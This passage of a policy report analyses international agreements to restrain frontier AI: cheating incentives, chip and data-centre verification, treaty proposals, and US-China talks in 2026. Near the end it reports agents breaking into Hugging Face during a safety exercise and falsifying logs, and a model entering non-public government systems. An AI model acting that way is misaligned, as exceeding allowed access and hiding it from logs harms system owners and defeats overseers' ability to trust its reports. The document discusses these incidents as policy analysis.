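Paying for restraint can give a state that is far behind a reason to catch up before it negotiates, because the leader in the example above pays only a laggard that might beat it.

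Stafford and Trager see a similar pattern in the NPT. In 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that the treaty should ban the spread of nuclear weapons, but offered little in return. American intelligence had judged several of the objecting countries capable of building a bomb within a decade. From 1967 the superpowers revised the draft to promise access to peaceful nuclear technology.

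The promise covered every member that gave up nuclear weapons, whether or not it could have built them, so states did not need to threaten anyone to qualify. But the payer also rewards many states that would never have raced. In a deal with many parties, a special payment to the most reckless state gives the others a reason to be reckless too, whereas in a two-party deal the payer only has to consider how its one rival will respond.

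Offering technology in exchange for restraint can also backfire. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that countries receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although one of them also found that NPT members were less likely to start a weapons programme. In AI, sharing chips and technical knowledge would carry the greatest risk.

### When cheating is worthwhile

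*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) estimates when two states would each keep an agreement they had made. The guarantees would come from a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could prove what the chip had done or block forbidden uses.

The calculation gives continued cooperation a value of 1. If a state cheats, the agreement collapses and both race. The race ends in catastrophe with probability P(doom), which is worth 0 to both states, and losing is also worth 0. Winning is worth U(W), and the first state to cheat wins with probability P(W|D). It keeps the agreement if

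U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest a value of 1.5 for winning and a 10% risk of catastrophe. Cheating is then worth 1.35 times the chance of winning, so the agreement holds if that chance is below 74%. The table shows the value of cheating at this risk and at a higher one.

| Cheater's chance of winning | Catastrophe risk 10% | Catastrophe risk 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.60 |
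| 74% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 80% | **1.08** | 0.96 |
| 90% | **1.22** | **1.08** |

A state with an 80% chance of winning would therefore cheat at a risk of 10%. It would cooperate if the risk were above about 17%, or if winning were worth less than about 1.39. Aarne and Petrie say that such a state might still join under plausible assumptions, which is true, but not under the ones in their own example. Above a risk of one third, no chance of winning would justify cheating. (The paper gives this limit as 1/U(W), but its own inequality implies 1 − 1/U(W).)

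The same calculation applies to joining an agreement, and it shows why a laggard might compensate a leader for joining. A leader with an 80% chance of winning expects 1.08 from a race, slightly more than the 1 it would get from an equal agreement. The laggard expects only 0.27 from a race. If the two can transfer value, the laggard could give the leader any amount between 0.08 and 0.73, and both would do better than by racing.

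The result depends heavily on how much a state values winning. If winning is worth 1.5, the agreement fails once the cheater's chance of winning exceeds 74%. If winning is worth 2, that limit falls to 56%. The calculation also treats defeat by a rival as equal to catastrophe, which is unrealistic. If losing is worth 0.3 and winning is still worth 1.5, the limit is 68%.

Extending the formula to more states suggests that larger agreements are more fragile. Suppose states value power in proportion to their share of it, so that winning everything is worth *n* times as much as an equal share among *n* states. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, cheating becomes worthwhile when a state's chance of winning exceeds 56% with two states, or 18.5% with six. Both thresholds are about a ninth higher than a state's chance in an equal race, but in the larger agreement six states, rather than two, might find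 such an advantage.

The hardware could either just report violations or block them. If it just reports them, rivals can respond quickly, but everyone still has chips they could use in a sudden race if the agreement collapses. If it blocks them, cheating is harder, but a state that gets around the block gains a larger lead while its rivals' chips remain restricted.

### What inspectors could find

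The next table combines findings from Baker and colleagues, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). The H100 is a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia.

| What to check | What looks feasible | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Tracking them from the few factories that can make them | Secret factories, if less advanced chips become enough |
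| Existing chips | Tracing most of them to an owner | Perhaps a million with no known owner |
| Large data centres | Finding sites with at least 10,000 H100s by satellite | Sites of 10,000 to 100,000 that someone has deliberately hidden |
| Small data centres | Following tips, chip sales and other intelligence | Finding them by their appearance or power use |
| Declared training runs | Interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers now, monitoring chips later | Monitoring devices that a determined state cannot fool |
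| Research | Noticing large experiments | Finding small ones |

Large data centres are easy to spot because of their cooling equipment. In one test, an automated classifier found every site above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container.

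Small sites matter if the limit on training is strict. A site with 1,000 H100 chips would take about a month to reach the cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, assuming each chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in practice. Satellites would probably miss such a site, so inspectors would have to rely on chip records and informants.

The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but has located data centres holding only 15% of the total. Rodriguez and Cox, describing a proposed US-China deal called Plan A, are more optimistic. They say that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare, and that a secret project could not keep pace with the declared ones. But 1% of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, and a secret project of that size would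 matter more during a pause, when the declared projects would not be advancing.

Baker and colleagues describe six possible layers of checks for declared sites. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. States could use people as sources almost immediately, but the technical layers need considerable development before they can withstand a state that is trying to cheat. Even so, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification as likely to be feasible at short notice, provided governments are willing and the monitored countries cooperate.

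Research is the hardest activity to check. Scher cites an analysis of two leading models from 2024, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations behind them took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Researchers still need much more computing power to confirm that an idea works at scale. Inspectors could also monitor the people involved, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide, and reward informants. The American financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects. Because a copied program is much harder to find than a scientist, these methods will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research.

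More parties would mean more places to search, but the United States and China could not track chips on their own. They would need help from at least three other governments, because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea share the market for the chips' memory with the American company Micron, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced production machines.

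### How quickly must they find it?

Nobody knows how long it would take to detect a secret AI project, because inspections for such projects don't exist yet. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, instead gives an illustrative calculation of how much time inspectors would have if the two leading countries agreed to pause.

The follower starts six months behind and makes most of its progress by learning from the leader. Once the leader pauses, the follower has less and less left to learn, so if it cheats from the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. It needs 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

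Inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation. In the example, a country gets 2.5 from the pause, 1 from an open race and 3.2 from cheating without being caught in time. If inspectors catch cheating in time with probability *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, which is no better than the pause once *p* reaches 32%. At the start, inspections meet that threshold even if they would take 31 months on average to find a violation.

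As the time to catch up shrinks, however, inspections must become more intensive, and eventually they cost more than the 1.5 that each country gains by pausing instead of racing. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8. If they cost twice as much, it cannot begin. If both countries commit to equal safety research, the pause becomes more valuable, which extends the 18.9-month limit to 25.5 months.

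Other countries would also be safer during a pause, so they could help pay for inspections. If they paid half, the cost to the two powers would halve. But each of them would prefer the others to pay.

A 32% chance of detection means that 68% of attempts would succeed, so a government might want more assurance. By Gan's formula, reducing the share that succeed to 10% at the start would require six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the pause. More evenly matched countries also have less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement at the original cost. Growth in computing power shortens the time, so a limit on new chips would also help.

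### Why inspection can reveal too much

Gan counts only the money and other resources that inspections use. States also worry about what inspectors might learn, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this worry is the main obstacle to arms control. Their model implies that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, two states could always find an agreement that made both better off, however tempting it was to cheat. But an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

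A state must be open enough for others to detect cheating, but not so open that they would rather exploit what they learn than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

Iraq is the clearest of these cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors because it feared that the United States would use their findings to overthrow its government. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. These cases show that the problem recurs, but not that it explains most failures of arms control.

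According to Coe and Vaynman, the problem is worst when the restricted activity is small and quick, takes place at many sites, looks like civilian work or happens close to other secrets. Frontier training is large and happens at relatively few sites, most of them run by companies. But the same data centres may also serve ordinary customers and intelligence agencies, and they hold the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. Unlike a missile, weights could be carried off by an inspector, and a copy could give a rival the whole system.

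Technology might reduce what inspectors need to see. Scher suggests that an AI system could review a company's code and report only whether it breaks the rules. The inspected state would have to trust that the system did not leak anything, and the other side would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the system. Friedman makes a similar objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that each side would still have to trust the initial declarations, the equipment and the inspectors.

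This trust is easier to build between two parties. Aarne and Petrie propose that each of two rival blocs make its own security processor and that every AI chip carry both. If the processors gave different results, the chip would lock, so neither bloc could exploit a secret flaw in its own design. Other countries could rely on the chips if they believed the blocs would not conspire.

The rules in such chips would also need regular updates. If every major state had to approve each update, any one of them could block it and perhaps disable everyone's chips. Majority voting would avoid this, but it would let a group of states write rules that harmed one of the others.

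Involving more countries in inspections also increases the number of people who could leak secrets, perhaps to a state outside the agreement. In Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the United States and China lead a wider coalition, but it gives particular support to independent checks by these two countries. If the two inspected each other and shared only their conclusions, other governments would have fewer secrets to leak, but they would have to trust the two powers' assurance that both had stopped.

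## What forms of agreement have been proposed for AI?

Proposals for restraining AI differ most in which states would start. Some would have the United States and China agree first and bring in other states later. Others would open a treaty to all states at once, or begin with middle powers. Instead of a treaty, a few strategists would rely on rivals' threats to sabotage one another.

The table compares five proposals. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues and Plan A both begin with the United States and China. Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out a draft treaty that any state could join. The fourth column describes a plan for a coalition of middle powers, and the last describes what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

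| | Scher and colleagues' draft | Plan A | Miotti's treaty | Middle-power coalition | Mutual deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join first? | United States and China | United States and China | Any two states | States with 20% of world output and 20% of world population | Nobody |
| What does it restrain? | Large training runs and some research | The pace of progress | Large AI systems | Dangerous AI research | Bids for dominance through AI |
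| What triggers the limit? | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, with approval needed from 10<sup>22</sup> | A shared ceiling on capabilities, which rises over time | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, with regulation from 10<sup>21</sup> | Agreed red lines | A rival's judgement that a bid is under way |
| What do members receive? | Supervised computing power and safe AI applications | Data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth | A promise to share benefits | Trade with other members | Nothing but their rivals' restraint |
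| What happens to outsiders? | No AI chips, then sanctions and, as a last resort, attack | No chips without a licence | Nothing | Trade limits that can grow into full isolation | Sabotage of any state that makes a bid |
| Who decides on changes? | The two powers, each with a veto | The powers, by bargaining | A yearly conference, later an agency | The members | Each state for itself |
| Are the terms fixed in advance? | Limits yes, rewards no | Mostly no | Limits yes, rewards no | Penalties yes | No |

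### The United States and China first

Scher and colleagues start with the two leading powers because no agreement could work without them, and because they expect the two to have enough influence to bring in nearly every other country. Those countries would accept the same limits, but the two powers would govern the agreement through a council that decides by consensus. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement can adapt faster if few states have to approve each change.

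Besides capping training, the agreement would require each member to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to a declared site within 120 days. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve in writing any training run between the two limits. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters, and the other members could still act against it if it then raced to develop AI. It is hard to see who could make the United States or China give up or disable their clusters if they left.

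Another problem is that inspections of suspicious sites need the council's consensus, so either power could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would have to rely on routine monitoring and its own intelligence services. The draft also lets a member act alone on credible evidence of a violation, with measures ranging from sanctions to cyberattacks and military strikes.

A more common objection is that countries outside the agreement could continue risky AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the draft originated, concedes that one reckless project could cancel out everyone else's restraint. Outsiders could also attract researchers, host work that members had banned, and undercut companies that have to pay for safety measures.

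MIRI proposes an agreement to control AI chips. If China, the United States and their close allies all took part, a country outside the agreement would find it virtually impossible to make the most advanced chips, and its existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Members would refuse to buy AI services from non-members, and poorer countries that joined would get technical help and pay less of the cost of monitoring.

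Controlling chips delays risky AI development, but perhaps not for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year. At that rate, what takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in about four years, and by their figures 16 H100s can do that much in around a week. An isolated country with few chips would improve its algorithms more slowly than the whole world has. Even so, algorithmic progress is why the draft restricts research and would eventually need almost every country to join.

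### Plan A

Plan A is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, American and Chinese cooperation delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries jointly control the supply of new chips and audit each other's data centres. They gradually raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on safety.

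Under Plan A, each government would regulate its own companies, and there would be no global regulator. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, told Rodriguez and Cox that companies would publish how they train their models and that everyone could check what the others were doing. Countries with major AI programmes or a part in the chip supply chain would join later.

The plan gives these later members little power. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in exchange for a share of the benefits. It calls including them a nice gesture rather than a necessity, since no other country can do much with AI, and it describes the chip-making countries as tightly controlled client states. This probably underestimates Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which control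 steps in chip production that neither power can yet replace and so could ask for much more than observer status.

In the scenario, China agrees because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that Chinese leaders would see it that way. It puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. It argues that a confident rising power may see no need for such an intrusive deal. One of Plan A's creators replies that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want the deal. That is plausible, and the race model by Roussel and colleagues also suggests that agreements work best between evenly matched states. But each power would then have to recognise its weaker position before the other lost interest.

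A slowdown also makes a later collapse of the agreement more dangerous, because computing power would keep accumulating. Kokotajlo expects that countries returning to the race might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as when they stopped. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this added danger matters little if catastrophe was almost certain anyway, but a lot if the original risk was only about 10%, because the extra chips could cause an explosive advance that would not otherwise have happened.

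Plan A's solution is for each country to be able to destroy the other's computing power. In Forethought's illustration, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips stop working unless China keeps sending them encrypted messages. The critical essay objects that a government might use this power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, if China's economy depended less on chips than America's, China might gain by destroying both countries' computing power.

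The planners give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Friedman cites their estimate of about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers learn so much from American ones that an American slowdown would slow them too.

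### A treaty open to every state

Any state could sign Miotti's treaty, which would take effect 60 days after the second ratification. No single government could therefore delay it by refusing to join. But the first two members could be countries with no AI industry, and the treaty has no penalties for states that stay out. Members would report suspected violations to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto a response.

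*International Agreements on AI Safety* points out that the chip supply chain, the harm from AI and the pressure to neglect safety all cross borders. This is a good reason for an agreement to cover many countries eventually, but a weaker reason to let any two countries start one. Two countries without frontier developers would give up very little by agreeing to a ban, and their ban would not restrain the countries that have such developers.

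Miotti offers the text as a template for world leaders, and that use is easier to defend. Governments could settle the wording early, and a treaty among smaller states might help establish a norm before the leading powers were ready to join. Governments would need to add a minimum participation clause naming those powers. Otherwise, the early members would accept restrictions while the leading powers continued the AI race.

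*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a conditional treaty instead, which would set a computation threshold and require audits of any AI development above it. The auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause the work if the audits showed an unacceptable risk. The treaty might appeal to a government that doubts the danger, since development would have to stop only if the audits showed such a risk.

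Nobody can yet test reliably for danger. The paper quotes the British institute's view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Weak tests will block many projects if developers must show that a system is safe, and will let many through if auditors must show that it is dangerous. The institutes would also need to include a Chinese one that both sides trusted. The paper lists the United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan among the places that had set up such bodies by early 2025, but not China.

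The paper found that even proposals with similar aims would start to regulate AI at thresholds that differ ten-thousandfold, from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Some would add a second threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could develop AI, giving members a stake in the work they had given up at home. One of these proposed treaties would also ban all development above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

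### A coalition of middle powers

Middle powers could start an agreement without either superpower. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that Europe, Australia, Canada and parts of Asia have to, because the United States and China have chosen to pursue their own interests instead of cooperating on safety. These middle powers cannot easily win an AI race or stop one alone. If they do nothing, they must hope that the winner keeps control of its AI and then respects their independence.

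Under the plan in the table, the coalition would use trade to press others to join. Members would stop selling AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. If an outsider crossed a red line in its research, all members would respond together, with penalties escalating from sanctions to a complete economic break. In extreme cases they would claim a right to self-defence. The plan's supporters hope that each new member would make staying out more expensive, until one superpower joined and left the other isolated.

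The plan would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of both global economic output and world population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Without India, the coalition would need many more countries to reach the population threshold. India's government currently prefers innovation to restraint.

A superpower that expected to build superintelligence within a few years might accept the penalties. It could also use threats or better offers to draw members away one at a time. Supporters of the plan suggest heavy penalties for members that defect, but concede that the coalition would hold together only if its governments were deeply convinced of the danger. They also think economic pressure could at least slow the superpowers and give the coalition time to build stronger deterrents.

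The US is already putting pressure on these countries. In August 2026, Reuters reviewed a draft American letter to the 35 signatories of a US statement on AI. The Jerusalem Post (2026) describes the letter as pressing them to choose sides. About two dozen countries had joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for AI, chips and minerals, including Japan and South Korea, whose industries would give a middle-power coalition much of its leverage. Some countries still avoid choosing between the superpowers, such as Kazakhstan, which has joined both Pax Silica and China's rival coalition (Taipei Times, 2026), but imposing sanctions on both superpowers would be much harder.

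Some advocates of cooperation among middle powers instead want these countries to pool their chips and researchers to build frontier AI. This could make them less dependent on the superpowers, but it would add another competitor to the race.

### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of restraint that does not require a signed agreement. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage such bids. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Their argument depends on AI projects being relatively easy to sabotage. States would not have to trust each other's promises, and a state that was behind in AI could protect itself without catching up.

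Nuclear deterrence, however, relies on a clear signal. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can see it. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that AI has no equivalent, and that governments would have to depend on experts who notoriously disagree. The objection is to Plan A's threat to destroy computing power, but it applies even more strongly to deterrence without a treaty, where the two sides have no agreed inspections or definitions. A state might attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

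Deterrence also does little about the risk that the United States or China loses control of its AI while the two advance at the same speed, because neither would be making a bid for dominance. The threats may also fail, and the states would then have to carry them out. When the teams in Bologna could undo one another's production, every type of team ended up poorer. Real sabotage could also escalate into war.

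Treaties do not remove the need for such threats. Scher and colleagues include a right to attack dangerous projects in their draft treaty because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the conditions for an attack. Under the draft, members should try sanctions first if time allows, explain any attack in public, and stop once the danger has passed. A treaty could therefore make deterrence less prone to error, provided states agreed on what counts as a violation.

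### How many states should decide?

Supporters of starting with two powers and supporters of including many are often answering different questions, since an agreement can bind many states while giving only a few of them a say. Each additional state with a veto makes agreement harder. If each had a 90% chance of accepting a proposed change, independently of the others, two states would both accept it 81% of the time, ten would all accept it 35% of the time, and thirty would all accept it only 4% of the time. Additional members without a veto do not have this effect, although they may demand something in return for joining.

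The drawback of a small council is that most members must obey rules they cannot change. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the two powers could amend the agreement by themselves, and the other members could only make recommendations. The council could add members or invite others to its discussions, and every member could attend a review conference every three years. Smaller states would still have no vote on limits that might close their own AI industries.

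Small states might also fear that the two powers would use the agreement to divide control of AI between them. One commenter on the critical essay argues that if a group of governments can carry out a fair plan, it can also carry out a nearly identical one that keeps the power for itself, and will prefer the second plan. Plan A's supporters reply that its openness rules would let the public see how developers train AI and would let companies in more countries reach the frontier. These rules protect other states only as long as the two powers follow them.

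The two-power approach is the better way to begin an agreement, because a pact that lacked either leading developer would leave most of the danger in place. But the agreement would have to expand, because other developers would catch up and the two powers need several other countries' help to control the chip supply. A council that gave votes to the main chip-producing states and a few representatives of the other countries would be slower, but more governments would have a reason to defend its decisions.

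### Fixed terms or open bargaining?

No AI proposal in the table pairs specific payments with specific limits, as the menu that helped the teams in Bologna did. Miotti gives exact limits, as do Scher and colleagues, but neither says how many chips or how much money a state would get for accepting them. Scher and colleagues also call their numbers guesses that negotiators should revisit. The middle-power plan sets penalties in advance rather than payments.

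This leaves open the part that caused the most trouble in the laboratory, where teams that bargained freely usually offered too little. A draft closer to the successful version would let a government choose, for example, between a strict cap with a large guaranteed share of supervised computing power and a looser cap with a smaller share. Plan A comes closest to putting a price on restraint at a later stage, when countries limit their economic growth through tradable allowances for computing power.

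Plan A mostly relies on open bargaining, though. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning after their release. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The critical essay objects that international agreements exist to narrow such disputes, as the World Trade Organization's procedures are supposed to do for trade. Without a procedure, governments may refuse to put their economies at each other's mercy.

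One of Plan A's creators answers that handling disputes case by case would still be much better than the present situation, and welcomes suggestions for a better procedure. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly despite their distrust. But those governments had a common enemy, and in AI each power's main rival would be the other. A stronger argument for flexibility is that nobody negotiating in 2028 could have put the discovery of 2031 on a menu, whereas the Bologna teams played a game whose rules never changed.

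Governments could instead agree in advance on a procedure for changing the terms, including what happens if they disagree. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body can tighten the cap at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both powers approve it. If they don't agree on a change, the existing cap stays. Better algorithms would let developers do more under the same cap each year, so in a deadlock the power that wanted the looser limit would gradually get its way, which is a slow form of free driving. Letting either power tighten the cap alone would prevent this, much as Weitzman's voting rule makes cuts easier than increases, but each government would then have to trust the other not to use that right to shut down its AI industry.

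## What have governments agreed so far?

By 5 December 2026, no government had publicly accepted a binding international limit on how far or how fast it develops frontier AI. The United States and China had agreed to talk and to warn each other about accidents. Larger groups of states had signed declarations and a human rights convention, and had set up a scientific panel.

The table compares the main texts. It includes one set of company promises, because governments arranged it and it comes closest to setting a limit.

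| Agreement | Parties | Limit on development | Checks | What a party gets in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear understanding, 2024 | United States and China | None, but humans must decide on nuclear use | None | The same promise |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | None | Each side reports its own incidents | The other side's reports |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States and China | None, but humans must take part in major military actions | None announced | The same promise |
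| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | None | Shared research |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Each company sets its own | Mostly the companies' own reports | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Mostly European states | None | National oversight and reports to other members | The same obligations |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | All UN members | None | None | Scientific advice |
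| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | China and 28 others | None reported | None reported | Cooperation on AI |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | None | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Shared alerts |

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held a formal dialogue on AI in May 2024 but did not hold another for more than two years, as Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Trump and Xi agreed to resume the dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

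Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China and the US held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, as part of their trade talks. Around the same time, Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

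The presidents adopted the dialogue and the alerts at their Washington summit later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official wording, under which the two countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Neither government promised to limit, test or open up anything. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, and analysts told CBS News that the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

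The two versions differ slightly in wording. The White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and said that both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese version refers to a dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The disagreement is harmless for now, but the two governments would need a separate term for systems that surpass humans if they ever wanted to restrict them.

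### What would count as an incident?

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel and what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the governments have not announced who will staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert. Without shared criteria, one country could still mistake the other's accident for an attack.

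Experts interviewed by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects an alert when an autonomous AI agent gains unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

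Two recent incidents show why the choice of threshold matters. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. That would probably require an alert under Triolo's threshold, but under Chan's only if it did serious damage. In the other, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. Australia is not a party to the bilateral channel, so even Triolo's threshold might not cover this incident, and the channel gives Australia no right to a warning.

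Triolo also points out that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, a government might not know about an incident and so could not pass on a warning.

Even a well-run channel would not verify restraint, because a government secretly racing would have no reason to report it. The channel could still reduce the danger of accidental war. It might also gradually bring the two governments' estimates of the risk closer together, if they shared enough about what had gone wrong.

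China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention the pre-release testing that Bessent hopes to discuss, according to EconoTimes. Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would restrict deployment but not training.

The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that the next session would take place on 27 November. By 5 December, neither government appeared to have published any results or confirmed that the session took place.

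Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows, because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. His explanation fits the race model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a small gap can make restraint harder than no gap.

### Humans and military decisions

The presidents' next agreement, reached in Shenzhen on 19 November, is known mainly from Bessent's public comments. He told CNBC the next day that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

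VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both Bessent's account and that of the Chinese state news agency, which says Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control. The Chinese account is compatible with Bessent's but much vaguer. Given the September disagreement over the name of the technology, the two governments may not have understood the conversation in the same way.

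Bessent did not define a major military action or explain how much human involvement is enough. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. A commander under pressure might also approve whatever the system recommended, which would satisfy the rule with little human judgement.

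In November 2024, Xi and the previous US president, Joe Biden, had made a narrower agreement that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen version would extend the principle to conventional warfare. Both cover only the use of AI, so a country could comply with them while training ever more capable models.

Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which may explain why it was possible. Neither country has to give up a lead in AI, and each has its own reasons not to let a machine start a war. A limit that slowed one country's progress would be much harder to agree on.

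A written promise would not necessarily be effective. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin signed up to a declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

### Chips and the trade truce

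On 16 November, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power, and smuggled chips another 7%.

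China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions violated the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended a pause in its own export limits on gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, this suggests that Beijing is keeping the trade truce alive while it waits to see how strictly Washington enforces the new rules.

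Under the trade truce, unlike the AI agreements, each country can withhold something the other needs and can quickly see whether goods are arriving. The two governments have discussed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side. They could in principle offer trade concessions, such as supervised access to chips, in exchange for restraint in AI. So far they have kept trade and AI separate, and the chip restrictions slow China without requiring the United States to slow down in return.

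Because officials conduct the AI dialogue as part of the trade talks, a trade dispute could interrupt it. The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

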